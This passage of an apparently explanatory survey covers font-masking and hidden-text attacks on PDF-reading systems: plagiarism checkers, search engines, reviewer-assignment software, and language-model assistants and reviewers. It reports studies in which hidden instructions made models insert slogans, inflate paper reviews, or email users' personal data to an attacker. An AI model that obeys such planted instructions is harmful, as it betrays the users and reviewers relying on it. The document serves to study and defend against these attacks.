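An attacker can get a low score by scrambling only some of the words. Suppose a checker counts only matches of at least five words in a row, and a random 60% of the words remain readable in the extracted text. The chance that any given five consecutive words are all readable is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. An instructor who copies a sentence out of the PDF to investigate could still get mostly readable words.

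A 2017 test of ten papers on one product is enough to show that an author could manipulate the score, but it is weak evidence about Turnitin today. Turnitin says it regularly updates its algorithms to counter tricks, though that general claim doesn't establish that it detects masking fonts. A university can find out by submitting a masked file of its own.

### Five papers in four search engines

Search engines index a PDF's extracted text, so someone who searches for those words can open a masked document and see unrelated advertising or illegal material. To test this, Markwood and colleagues masked five well-known papers as gibberish and submitted them to four search engines. The results were the same for all five papers.

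| Search engine | Indexed the papers | Attack succeeded | Evaded spam detection | Papers stayed in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yahoo! | Yes | Yes | Not at first, later yes | Yes |
| DuckDuckGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three successes may not be independent, because Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo have long drawn many of their results from Bing. A single weakness in Bing's indexing could account for much of the table.

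The 2017 abstract names Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo as affected, which fits the table. The abstract of a 2020 patent on the same work by Liu, Lu and colleagues, *Content masking attacks against information-based services and defenses thereto*, mentions only "various search engines". In the abstract of *Content Subversion*, the 2025 extension, Xiong et al. report that they also placed masked content in Google's index, but they give neither a success rate nor a reason for the difference from 2017.

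The cause is still unclear. Google indexed the papers in 2017 but then removed them as spam, so its spam filter, rather than a better way of reading PDFs, may have stopped the attack. If so, the attack may have succeeded later because the filter changed or the masked files looked less like spam. The researchers may also have used different fonts or counted success differently. Read cautiously, the results show only that Google resisted one version of the attack in 2017 and accepted some version by 2025.

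*Content Subversion* also extends the attack to QR codes and one-dimensional barcodes. Xiong et al. call these demonstrations compelling, but their abstract includes no figures for them. The attack on one-dimensional barcodes could plausibly use the barcode font, which draws a pattern of bars for each character. If the font links a character to the wrong pattern, the file stores one product number and the printed label scans as another. People can't read bars, so a clerk who checks the number in the file would approve the wrong label. Anyone checking such a file should scan the printed or rendered code and compare the result with the stored number.

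### Language models that read PDFs

Whether a masking font deceives a language-model service depends largely on whether the service extracts the text or reads images of the pages, as in the six-platform test by Luo and colleagues described earlier. They recommend rendering the page and applying computer vision when reading a PDF correctly matters for security.

Some assistants switch between the two methods, so a small, plausible change to the extracted text can be more dangerous than scrambling all of it. Tritium tried one font that turned the extracted text into nonsense and another that replaced it with plausible words. Nonsense tended to prompt the assistants to render the page and use OCR, but they had no reason to do so when the extracted text had "Delaware" where the page showed "Maryland". Every platform tested reported that a contract in Word format was under Delaware law, and most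 made the same mistake with a PDF.

An operator can test whether a service reads the displayed page or the extracted text by uploading a harmless file in which the page displays one ordinary word and the extractor returns another, then asking which word the document contains. The test should include both a short file and a long one, since Liu and Ming found a web interface that behaved differently for the two. Word documents need a separate test if the service accepts them. If the service answers with the displayed word for one file, that doesn't prove it never extracts text.

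#### Instructions behind harmless text

False text is more dangerous when it contains an instruction. Xiong and colleagues used altered fonts to hide instructions in harmless-looking web pages and PDFs, then asked language models to process them. Some instructions were meant to make the model add a company slogan to its answer, and others a political view.

| Content the attacker wanted in the answer | Success with web pages | Success with PDFs |
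|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 46.67% | 70.00% |
| Political view | 20.00% | 63.33% |

The researchers interpret the lower rates for political content as a sign of stricter safeguards. For PDFs, the gap is weak evidence of this. The rates of 70.00% and 63.33% fit samples of 30, where they would differ by only two trials. The gap between web pages and PDFs is larger, and the researchers attribute it to interference from the markup in web pages.

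Repeating the instruction raised the success rate from 10% to as much as 50%. For the slogan, the success rate fell from 40% at the top of the document to 20% at the bottom.

GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable of the six models, at 76.67% for slogans and 80% for political views, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had lower rates. The paper suggests that more capable models may be easier to manipulate. But an attack succeeds only if the service passes the hidden text to the model and the model follows it. The study measured only the final answer, so differences in how the services convert files could also explain the pattern. All six models are now old, so the ranking is a poor guide for choosing a current one.

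The same team tested whether a document could make an assistant leak private information. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool that the user had already authorised, so it could send email from the user's Gmail account without asking again. The user had also mentioned personal data earlier in the chat. Each percentage below comes from 60 tests.

| Data in the chat | Direct instruction | Direct, after a genuine email request | Disguised instruction |
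|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 50% | 75% | 91.67% |
| Age | 66.67% | 96.67% | 100% |
| Phone number | 43.33% | 70% | 90% |
| Location | 30% | 63.33% | 86.67% |
| US Social Security number | 0% | Generally refused | 20% |
| Credit card number | 0% | Generally refused | 30% |

After a genuine email request, the model sometimes removed the most sensitive numbers but still sent the attacker a message.

The paper's statistics don't fit this table well. In its regression, only the sensitivity of the data has a clear effect, and the wording of the instruction has none. But disguising the instruction raised leaked locations from 18 in 60 to 52 in 60, which is too large an increase to dismiss as chance. The table is probably more reliable, though the paper doesn't resolve the conflict.

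As with the calendar theft in the image attack, asking the user to confirm each message would give them a chance to stop the leak.

### Labels that a program takes on trust

Programs also rely on parts of a PDF that don't appear on the page. The research repository arXiv asks authors who write in TeX, a typesetting system popular among scientists, to upload their source files instead of a PDF. A program checks for PDFs made with TeX and rejects them.

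Luo and Zhang, in *All Our TeX Source Are Not Belong to You*, worked out what triggers the checker by uploading files that differed slightly. It flagged a PDF if either of two fields naming the software that made it contained "tex" without a following "t", or if a certain font label contained "CMR", the abbreviation of TeX's default typeface. The word "vertex" in one of those fields was enough to trigger it, so the checker sometimes flags innocent files. It also misses deliberate evasion, because whoever makes the file can change the fields and the font label without visibly altering the page.

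The researchers go further and argue that no checker can reliably tell which software produced a PDF. As evidence, they built a program that rewrites the drawing commands of a TeX file in the style of Typst, another typesetting system, with almost no visible change. This is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Luo concedes in *All Our TeX Source Are Not Belong to You* (2026), a blog post with the same main title as the paper, that the prototype is probably only a toy that works on a test file.

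When the two researchers reported the bypass in October 2025, arXiv replied that it was not a security risk, because source files are not always mandatory and a human moderator is still involved. That is reasonable for arXiv, because evading the checker lets an author get around a formatting policy but doesn't show readers false text. It would be less reasonable for a service that used the same fields to decide whether an invoice or certificate was authentic.

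### Disguised fonts as protection

Some people use the same mismatch to keep programs from reading their writing. *Preventing Website Content Plagiarism and Indexing* (Lera, 2015), a patent application for the web company Go Daddy, proposes fonts that display readable text while the page's code contains different characters. *Prevention of Web Scraping and Copy and Paste of Content* (Wei, 2024), also a patent application, describes a system that can generate such fonts when someone requests a page. Both aim to make copied text useless.

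ShieldFont (2026) uses the idea against companies that collect web pages to train AI models. According to Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, the font's makers want to make collection too expensive to be worthwhile and don't claim that the false text damages a model. The protection works only against software that reads the page's code. OCR on a screenshot recovers the real words, and anyone who downloads the font can work out the substitutions, as the makers showed with their own file.

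Disguised fonts are a serious problem for blind readers because screen readers speak the text in the code. Blind readers hear the decoy words, while sighted visitors see the real ones. ShieldFont includes a beta feature that gives screen readers the real text, but a scraper may be able to collect that version too. A publisher who completely blocks scrapers from it also blocks the blind readers who need it. Disguised fonts interfere with in-page search and automatic translation for the same reason, since both use the text in the code.

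Proofpoint found a phishing kit that used custom web fonts to disguise the source code of a fake login page for a large US bank. Other mismatches are harmless. Forensics Wiki's *Arabic PDFs* describes advanced Arabic fonts whose text comes out as gibberish because the extractor can't infer the characters from their shapes. A service that automatically rejected every mismatch would therefore turn away some legitimate Arabic documents. It can instead withhold the extracted text from later steps, use the page image, and ask the sender for a plain-text copy if the exact wording matters.

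## Protecting automated reviewer assignment from disguised papers

The chairs of a large conference can't read every submission before they choose its reviewers. The leading security conferences received over 3,000 papers in 2020, and according to Eisenhofer and colleagues, major machine-learning conferences regularly have to assign more than 10,000 papers to over 7,000 reviewers. Software therefore estimates how well each reviewer's past papers match each submission and proposes an assignment. An author who can shift that estimate may be able to get a friend assigned as a reviewer or prevent a critic from being assigned.

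In a collusion ring, authors and reviewers agree to review each other's papers favourably, whatever their quality. Efforts against such rings have concentrated on bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, note that the computer-vision conference CVPR and the language-processing venue ACL Rolling Review have abolished bidding. Without bids, assignment depends more heavily on text matching, so it matters more whether the matching can be manipulated.

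### How software scores a reviewer against a paper

Many matching systems turn each paper into a vector, a list of numbers, and compare two papers by the angle between their vectors. The cosine similarity of vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two papers score 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common, and their lengths do not affect the score.

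Suppose the software counts only the words "antenna" and "password". A submission contains "antenna" 31 times and does not contain "password". Two reviewers, Avery and Blake, have three papers each.

| Reviewer | Counts of "antenna" and "password" in each paper | Similarity to the submission | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | (48, 14), (30, 40), (0, 50) | 0.96, 0.60, 0 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
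| Blake | (40, 30), (40, 30), (40, 30) | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Blake, who always works near the subject, ranks higher by the mean, while Avery, who has written one paper very close to it, ranks higher by the maximum. Conferences use both rules, but Hsieh and colleagues report that organisers generally prefer the maximum because it has given more accurate matches.

If the conference uses the mean, Avery can still win without the author changing anything, by deleting the second and third papers from the profile. This raises Avery's score to 0.96. Or the author can leave the visible page unchanged and make 24 of the 31 occurrences of "antenna" extract as "password". Avery then scores 0.81 and Blake 0.80. Changing 23 would not be enough, because with these archives Avery has the higher mean only when "password" outnumbers "antenna" by more than three to one.

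Real systems use thousands of words and usually compress the counts first. INFOCOM, a large networking conference, adopted latent semantic indexing, which combines words that tend to occur in the same papers. Its system reduced the counts to 400 dimensions. If the matrix $U_k$ holds these $k$ dimensions and $x$ holds a paper's weighted word counts, the paper's position is $U_k^{\mathsf T}x$. The formula is linear, so an attacker can calculate which words will move a paper towards a given reviewer.

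The Toronto Paper Matching System, which NeurIPS, ICML and the security conference ACM CCS have used, describes a paper as a mixture of topics. Its code is not public, so Eisenhofer and colleagues studied Autobid, the open-source version described earlier. Autobid merges a reviewer's papers into one archive, so there are no per-paper scores to average or take the maximum of. It multiplies each topic's share of the archive by its share of the submission, then adds up the results. For a submission that is 60% networking and 40% cryptography, a reviewer with the same mixture scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A pure networking specialist scores higher, at 0.6, despite being a less close match.

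SPECTER, the default model on the conference platform OpenReview, is a neural network that turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. Its developers trained it to give two papers similar numbers if one cites the other. It ignores the body of the paper, so an attacker has much less text to work with but also needs to change much less.

After scoring, an optimiser looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity, within limits on each reviewer's workload and without conflicts of interest. A high score makes a reviewer likely to get a paper but doesn't guarantee it, because the optimiser may give that reviewer other papers instead.

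### Masked papers: PDF Mirage and PDFPhantom

Markwood and colleagues tested masking fonts on their own reproduction of the INFOCOM system, with the 114 programme committee members of a well-known security conference as the reviewers. They trained the system on 2,094 of the members' recent papers and used 100 others as submissions.

The attack ranks the submission's distinctive words by frequency, does the same for the target reviewer's papers, and pairs the two lists. A masking font then makes the extractor return the reviewer's word where the page displays the author's. Starting with the most frequent words saves effort, since a single pair such as "antenna" and "password" can change dozens of occurrences.

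The counting rule given earlier means that the number of fonts grows more slowly than the number of words. Suppose the page displays "router" and "packet" while the extractor returns "cipher" and "secret". One masking font is enough for both pairs if the author uses the ordinary font for letters that stay the same. A third pair, with "uplink" displayed and "attack" extracted, requires a second masking font. If all the masked words are lowercase, 26 fonts are always enough. Markwood and colleagues measured how many words and fonts each of the 100 papers needed.

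They also matched a paper to three reviewers at once. This is harder if the reviewers work on different subjects, because text that moves the paper towards one reviewer may move it away from another. If the three subjects had nothing in common, the paper could reach a similarity of at most $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with all three reviewers. Another reviewer who works on two of those subjects might then score higher.

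The experiment shows that the matching method processed masked text as if it were genuine, but it did not test INFOCOM itself. INFOCOM's committee had more than 400 members, so a targeted reviewer would have faced more competition than among the 114 in the experiment. In their 2025 extension, Xiong et al. again report an attack on a reproduced INFOCOM system, so the result doesn't establish what the conference's current software would do.

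Tran and Jaiswal presented PDFPhantom at the IEEE conference UEMCON in 2019. Hsieh and colleagues describe PDFPhantom and PDF Mirage as research that manipulated a paper's embedded fonts to get the paper assigned to a colluding reviewer. Their description gives no success rate, test size or countermeasure for PDFPhantom, so it is evidence that the attack exists, but an organiser can't use it to estimate the risk.

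### Attacks that change the visible text

An author who can change the words that people read doesn't need a font trick. Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated reviewer assignment for the 43rd IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, with its 165 reviewers and 32 real submissions. Their attacker can select or remove reviewers without an accomplice, so an author could get rid of a likely critic.

The attack alternates between searching for suitable word counts and editing the paper. The search first finds a change in the counts that would give the desired ranking, with limits on the total change and on the change to any one word. The attacker then edits the paper to produce those counts. A sentence written to include "password" also adds other words, so the search continues from the edited paper's actual counts.

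An attacker with full access to the system could remove any reviewer the system had initially assigned and choose the whole set of reviewers. An attacker with only public information got a chosen reviewer assigned in up to 90% of cases and removed one in up to 81%.

The attacks behind these results included invisible changes to the file. According to Hsieh and colleagues, the success rate without PDF tricks stayed below 70%, even with aggressive editing. The targeted reviewers were also close to the top before any changes, ranking sixth to tenth. Getting all five selected took a median of 5,968 added or removed words, far too many to pass as a normal revision. Topic models give each word little weight, so an attacker has to change many words, and hidden text keeps those changes out of sight.

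#### A single paper in the profile and a few sentences in the abstract

Hsieh and colleagues attacked SPECTER without altering the PDF. The colluding reviewer reduces their profile to the one paper most similar to the submission. The author then uses a language model to help edit the abstract to resemble that paper.

In one example, the submission connects language models with image models, while the reviewer's paper is about robots that search for objects. The edited abstract mentions such robots as an application, which is true and seems natural. The author can also use technical terms from the reviewer's paper in their everyday senses. For example, "manifold", a kind of mathematical space, can appear in "has increased manifold".

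The researchers used 3,218 accepted papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023. They chose pairs in which the reviewer ranked far down the paper's list, and measured how often the attack moved the reviewer to the top. Most papers get between three and six reviewers.

| Editing | Starting rank | Pairs tested | Reached first place | Reached the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised by a person | 101 | 25 | 76% | 92% |
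| Automatic | 20 | 100 | 90% | 98% |
| Automatic | 101 | 300 | 74% | 93% |
| Automatic | 501 | 100 | 60% | 83% |
| Automatic | 1,001 | 100 | 48% | 67% |

Starting from rank 101 is hard, because OpenReview sets the score to zero for any reviewer below the first hundred. The 92% figure comes from 23 successes in 25 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 98%. The automatic tests were larger, but nobody checked those abstracts before scoring them, so the two sets of tests are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

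Each half of the attack is much less effective alone. Reducing the profile to one paper, without changing the abstract, moved the reviewer from rank 101 into the top five in 41% of cases. Editing only the abstract did so in 32% of cases when the system took the mean over the reviewer's papers, and in 49% when it took the maximum.

Keeping the current committee secret offers little protection, because colluders can test an attack on last year's public list of reviewers. The researchers compared each reviewer's rank after the attack among the 2022 reviewers with their rank among the 2023 reviewers, and found a correlation between 0.62 and 0.93, depending on the starting rank.

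### Who can deny what

Hsieh and colleagues argue that PDF tricks lack plausible deniability. A researcher caught with a doctored file risks their career, while an odd abstract can be blamed on bad writing.

To test the second claim, they asked 58 people with reviewing experience to skim papers and answer short questions about the abstracts. Some abstracts came from the automatic attack. A language model had paraphrased the others, so that traces of machine writing would not give the attack away. The participants, who did not know the purpose of the study, returned 116 short reviews.

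No participant suspected malice. Participants found the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24.2% of the reviews of manipulated abstracts, compared with 6.3% for paraphrased abstracts. They reported incoherence in 25.8% and 14.6%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

Hsieh and colleagues call the complaint rates for manipulated abstracts "not much higher", which understates the difference for inconsistency, where the rate was nearly four times as high. Their conclusion about deniability still holds, because manipulated papers are probably rare. If one paper in 100 is manipulated and the rates above apply, fewer than 4% of complaints about inconsistency will concern a manipulated paper. A chair who treated these complaints as proof of manipulation would mostly accuse innocent authors.

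The attack would probably be harder to notice in practice than it was in the study. Nobody polished the manipulated abstracts or changed the rest of each paper, whereas a real author could also mention the new topic in the introduction. But the participants spent only about ten minutes on each paper, and a full review might uncover more.

The claim about PDFs is right for a selective mask. A faulty font may produce gibberish, but it is very unlikely to turn the author's main terms into a particular reviewer's favourite words. Stray hidden text is easier to excuse, since scanned documents often contain an invisible text layer. Even damning evidence does little to deter attackers if the conference never compares the page with the extracted text.

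Deniability helps a person fight an accusation more than it helps them keep the reviewer they were assigned. A chair can replace a reviewer without proving that anyone cheated, as chairs already do for conflicts of interest. Replacing a reviewer can therefore require much weaker evidence than punishing someone.

### What an organiser can change

#### The text used for matching

| Text used for matching | Masking fonts and hidden text | Edits to the visible text | Main drawback |
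|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the PDF | Effective | Effective, but may take many changes | Trusts whatever the file contains |
| Recognised from images of the pages | Mostly ineffective | Effective, but may take many changes | Processing time and recognition errors |
| Title and abstract typed into a form | Ineffective | Effective with a few sentences | Ignores the body of the paper |

Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend OCR but warn that it can't stop every manipulation. Processing time is less of an obstacle for a conference than for a search engine. If OCR takes one second per page, one processor can process 3,000 papers of 15 pages each in 12.5 hours, and the conference only has to do this once a year.

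SPECTER's scores typically come from an abstract that the author types into a web form, so a masked PDF doesn't affect them. But the typed abstract can differ from the one in the PDF, and reviewers mostly read the PDF. An organiser can compare the typed abstract with the one displayed on the page and ask the author to explain any substantial difference, though some authors will have revised one version and forgotten to update the other.

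File checks are still worthwhile whichever text the system uses, because Luo and colleagues list academic submission platforms among the systems that PDFs with false text can mislead.

#### Limits on reviewers' profiles

Requiring a minimum number of papers per profile addresses the easier half of the attack on SPECTER, in which colluding reviewers remove papers from their profiles. Hsieh and colleagues had these reviewers keep one, two, five or ten papers, and the attack became less successful as the number rose. A minimum can also cause problems for honest reviewers, because someone who has changed fields may want to remove old papers and a new researcher may not have ten. An organiser could set a lower minimum for people with few publications and have a person approve exceptions.

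OpenReview and the Toronto system also let reviewers add publications by typing in a title and an abstract. A colluder could invent a perfect match this way, so the organiser should check manual entries against a public bibliography or leave them out of the score.

Taking the mean reduces the influence of one suspiciously similar paper, but it can overlook a reviewer with real expertise in a narrow subject. Hsieh and colleagues suggest the 75th percentile as a compromise. In the earlier example, Avery's scores of 0, 0.60 and 0.96 have a 75th percentile of 0.78 with linear interpolation, just below Blake's 0.80. If a profile contains only one paper, the mean, 75th percentile and maximum are equal, so changing the rule achieves little without also requiring a minimum number of papers.

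#### Randomised assignment

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating manipulation in peer review via randomized reviewer assignments*, proposed making the assignment partly random. The optimiser chooses a probability $F_{rp}$ that reviewer $r$ gets paper $p$, and the organiser sets a ceiling $q$:

$$\max_F \sum_{r,p} s_{rp}F_{rp}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le F_{rp}\le q$$

Here $s_{rp}$ is the similarity score, and the usual workload limits apply. The software then draws a random assignment using these probabilities. With $q$ set to 0.5, even a reviewer with a perfect score gets the paper at most half the time.

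The ceiling works even if nobody detects the manipulation, whether it involved a font, an abstract or a bid. It also limits "torpedo reviewing", in which someone tries to get assigned a paper in order to reject it. This threat applies to text matching too, because a hostile reviewer who has seen a preprint could prune their profile to match it without the author's help.

Limiting the probability of any one assignment sometimes replaces a good match with a weaker one. If a paper needs one reviewer, and the best two candidates score 0.96 and 0.80, a ceiling of 0.5 lowers the expected score from 0.96 to 0.88. In a large committee the next candidate is often almost as good, which is consistent with the very small loss Hsieh and colleagues report from laboratory tests and several real deployments.

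Capping the probability of assigning any one reviewer to any one paper doesn't stop persistent or well-organised colluders. A reviewer with a 50% chance of getting a targeted paper at each of three conferences has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once, if the draws are independent. Three colluding reviewers who each have a 50% chance of getting the same paper will supply 1.5 of its reviewers on average. Organisers therefore also need to look for groups whose members repeatedly review each other's papers.

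#### Checks on outliers

The platform usually has a reviewer's full publication list as well as the shortened profile, and can calculate the score from each. A reviewer who ranks 101st with the full list and first with the profile deserves a closer look. At a conference with 7,900 reviewers, if one in 20 prunes their profile heavily for good reasons, the check could flag about 400 of them. Checking only the reviewer-paper pairs that the software is about to assign would keep the work manageable.

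Conferences that match papers to reviewers using extracted text can run a similar test by scoring each paper twice, once from that text and once from OCR. A few misread words should hardly affect the ranking, but a mask aimed at a reviewer is meant to change it. This check focuses on mismatches that affect the assignment, and it won't reveal an edited abstract.

In either case, the chair can start by giving the paper to the next suitable reviewer. If the same names keep appearing over several years, an investigation may be justified.

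#### Safeguards since the research

Hsieh and colleagues reported their results to the conference platform concerned, which then introduced safeguards that organisers can use. One major AI conference has used them, and organisers of later venues have expressed interest. The paper describes the safeguards as platform and algorithm changes based on its recommendations, but doesn't specify which ones or measure how much they reduce the attack's success. Organisers therefore can't assume that the platform protects their conference by default, and should ask which safeguards are available and whether they are switched on.

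The organiser can also test the settings on last year's papers and reviewers. The test would take a sample of pairs that ranked around 101st, reduce each reviewer's profile to the most similar paper that the rules allow, and recalculate the ranks. If many of those reviewers reach the top five, the profile rules are too loose. The organiser can then rerun the sample with a higher minimum, a different averaging rule and a ceiling on probabilities to see how much each change would help and how much it would lower the quality of honest matches.

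## Handling hidden instructions to language-model reviewers

Assigning reviewers carefully achieves little if a reviewer uploads the paper to a chatbot and pastes its answer into the review form. An author who expects this can hide an instruction in the paper that asks for a favourable review.

### The papers found in July 2025

In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden such instructions in papers on arXiv, using white or microscopic letters. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers, one more than the original report. The instructions fell into four categories:

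- Ten papers told the model to write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning any weaknesses.
- Three told it to recommend acceptance.
- Two combined these demands.
- Three supplied an outline for the review, with major strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention.

An editor would probably find the outlined reviews hardest to recognise, because they would contain some criticism.

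The count of 18 is weak evidence of how common the practice is. A phrase search misses any instruction worded differently, and an author can remove the text before posting the paper publicly. Most conference submissions are not public. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers indexed by Google Scholar, but those searches had the same limits.

One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended it as a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI where the rules forbid it. The 18 papers contain only six different hidden texts, which suggests that authors copied from one another. Lin allows that some did so naively.

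### Rules before and after the discovery

When the papers came to light, the rules on reviewers' use of language models varied widely. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. The publisher Elsevier banned reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allowed some assistance if the reviewer disclosed it. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) reports that two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and CVPR, explicitly forbade giving any 2025 submission to a language model.

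Some venues have since become stricter with authors. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that the machine-learning conference ICLR classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. ICLR also requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output.

The 2026 rules of ICML, another machine-learning conference, cover unethical conduct in general. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, the programme chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee investigate suspected violations and can impose sanctions or reject papers. ICML also keeps a list of offenders' names and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.

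Other venues use language models in their official review process. Since its 2026 conference, AAAI has given every paper an AI-generated review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. A hidden instruction in a paper could distort the AI-generated review.

### How much a hidden instruction changes a review

Published results for hidden instructions range from almost no effect to complete control. Much of the variation comes from the scores the model gives without an attack, how the PDF reaches it, what the reviewer asks it to do, and which model is used.

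#### Scores that are already high

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) describes the most extensive test from that year. Ten models reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2024, once unaltered, once with an instruction to be favourable and once with an instruction to be hostile. The table shows how often six of the models rated a submission borderline accept or better, and how often they gave a rating that was not on the form.

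| Model | No instruction | Favourable | Hostile | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

The human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time. Mistral Medium accepted nearly everything without an attack, so a favourable instruction could hardly raise its rate, but its response to the hostile instruction shows that it was easy to control. More than half of the ratings from Llama and DeepSeek were invalid, so their apparent resistance to the hidden instruction may have the same cause as their failure to follow the form.

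Collu and colleagues saw the same ceiling effect when they added one of the instructions found on arXiv to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the model still listed weaknesses. GPT-4o already rated both papers highly without the instruction, which left little room for an increase.

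Their own instructions worked better. In a larger test with 26 rejected ICLR papers, GPT-4o's average rating was 7.93 without an attack and 9.79 or 9.01 with one, depending on the instruction. For a conference, though, a rise from 8 to 9 may matter less than one from 5 to 6, which can turn a rejection into an acceptance. A chair should measure that change in decision, which another study of the same problem refers to in its title, *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025).

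#### How the text reaches the model

Keuper's main experiment added the instruction to text that software had already extracted. It therefore shows how a model responds to an instruction, but not how often hidden text in a PDF reaches the model.

In a separate test, Keuper checked whether hidden text survives conversion. ChatGPT and the extraction library PyMuPDF kept both white and tiny text, while Gemini's web service kept neither. The conversion tool Mistral OCR kept the hidden text when given a PDF but not when given an image of the page, so a tool with "OCR" in its name may still use the text stored in the file.

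Collu and colleagues report successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash using tiny white text in PDFs, which seems to conflict with Keuper's finding. Google may have changed its service between the tests, or the service may have processed the files differently.

Giving a model both the text and an image of the page can help it notice differences between them. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted manipulative text into 50 rejected papers and tested four automated review systems. Their own system, which used both forms, noticed the text in only eight of the 50 papers and mostly treated it as a serious ethical violation. Its average score rose from 6.44 to 6.70, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85, so some papers' scores changed much more than the average. The average score from a competing system, AI Reviewer, rose from 6.68 to 8.00.

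#### What the reviewer asks for

The effect of a hidden instruction can depend on what the reviewer asks the model to do. In Lin's tests, it had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Collu and colleagues collected four realistic requests from researchers, ranging from 130 to over 1,000 words. Hidden instructions to write a favourable review worked with all four. An instruction to plant unusual characters in the review was less reliable, succeeding in 58% to 93% of cases depending on the request.

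The form of a hidden instruction also affects how well it works. Collu and colleagues attribute part of their success to formatting that makes the instruction look like part of the user's request. A chair who sees one crude example fail therefore can't conclude that hidden instructions are harmless.

#### Which model writes the review

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested 12 models, four of them released in 2026, on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each altered paper contained one instruction hidden with a masking font. The researchers looked at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 before the attack. The pooled figures in the table are calculated from the results for the three conferences.

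| Model | Release | Papers scored 8 or more without attack | Lower-scored papers that gained | Lower-scored papers that reached 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 68% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.4% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 70% | 77% | 66% |

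A recent release date does not guarantee resistance. The two GPT-5.4 models resisted well, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the test, was among the most vulnerable. Some of the gains for the resistant models may be ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper. GPT-5.4-mini has a perfect record in the last column partly because it almost never gave any paper an 8.

High scores given without an attack again affect what the percentages mean. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave 86% of the ICLR 2025 papers at least an 8 without an attack. The attack raised 63% of the remaining papers to that level, but those papers were less than 9% of the whole sample. A conference that relied on this model would have a serious problem with undeserved high scores even if every author were honest.

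The most effective position for the instruction also varies. With Gemini 3 Flash, text at the end of the paper worked best, raising 91% of the lower scores. In Xiong and colleagues' earlier tests with slogans, the top of a document was more effective. Checking only the first page is therefore not enough.

Models built for reviewing may be harder to manipulate. *SafeReview* (2026) found that hidden instructions raised the average rating across the AI reviewers it tested from 5.72 to 7.33. Ratings from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose by 4.26 points, but those from DeepReviewer-14B, a specialised model, rose by only 0.31. The researchers then trained a reviewer against an attacker that improved along with it. This reviewer resisted manipulation better than the original DeepReviewer in all three attack set-ups. An attacker who studies the finished model could still find new weaknesses.

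A model that ignores every hidden instruction can still be influenced by the way a paper is written. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) raised AI review scores by changing only how papers presented their content, and describes hidden text as a weakness that developers can patch. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. Many hidden instructions raise scores by more, but rewriting breaks no obvious rule and a file check doesn't detect it.

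### Markers that reveal a chatbot's review

Organisers can use the same weakness to detect reviewers who use language models against the rules. They hide an instruction in each paper for language models to include certain words in the review, then search the submitted reviews for those words.

#### What ICML did in 2026

ICML let reviewers state their preference between two policies. Policy A prohibited language models entirely, and Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

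Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the method from the organisers' side in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. A hidden instruction in the PDF asked any language model to use both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, the instruction worked more than 80% of the time with most models.

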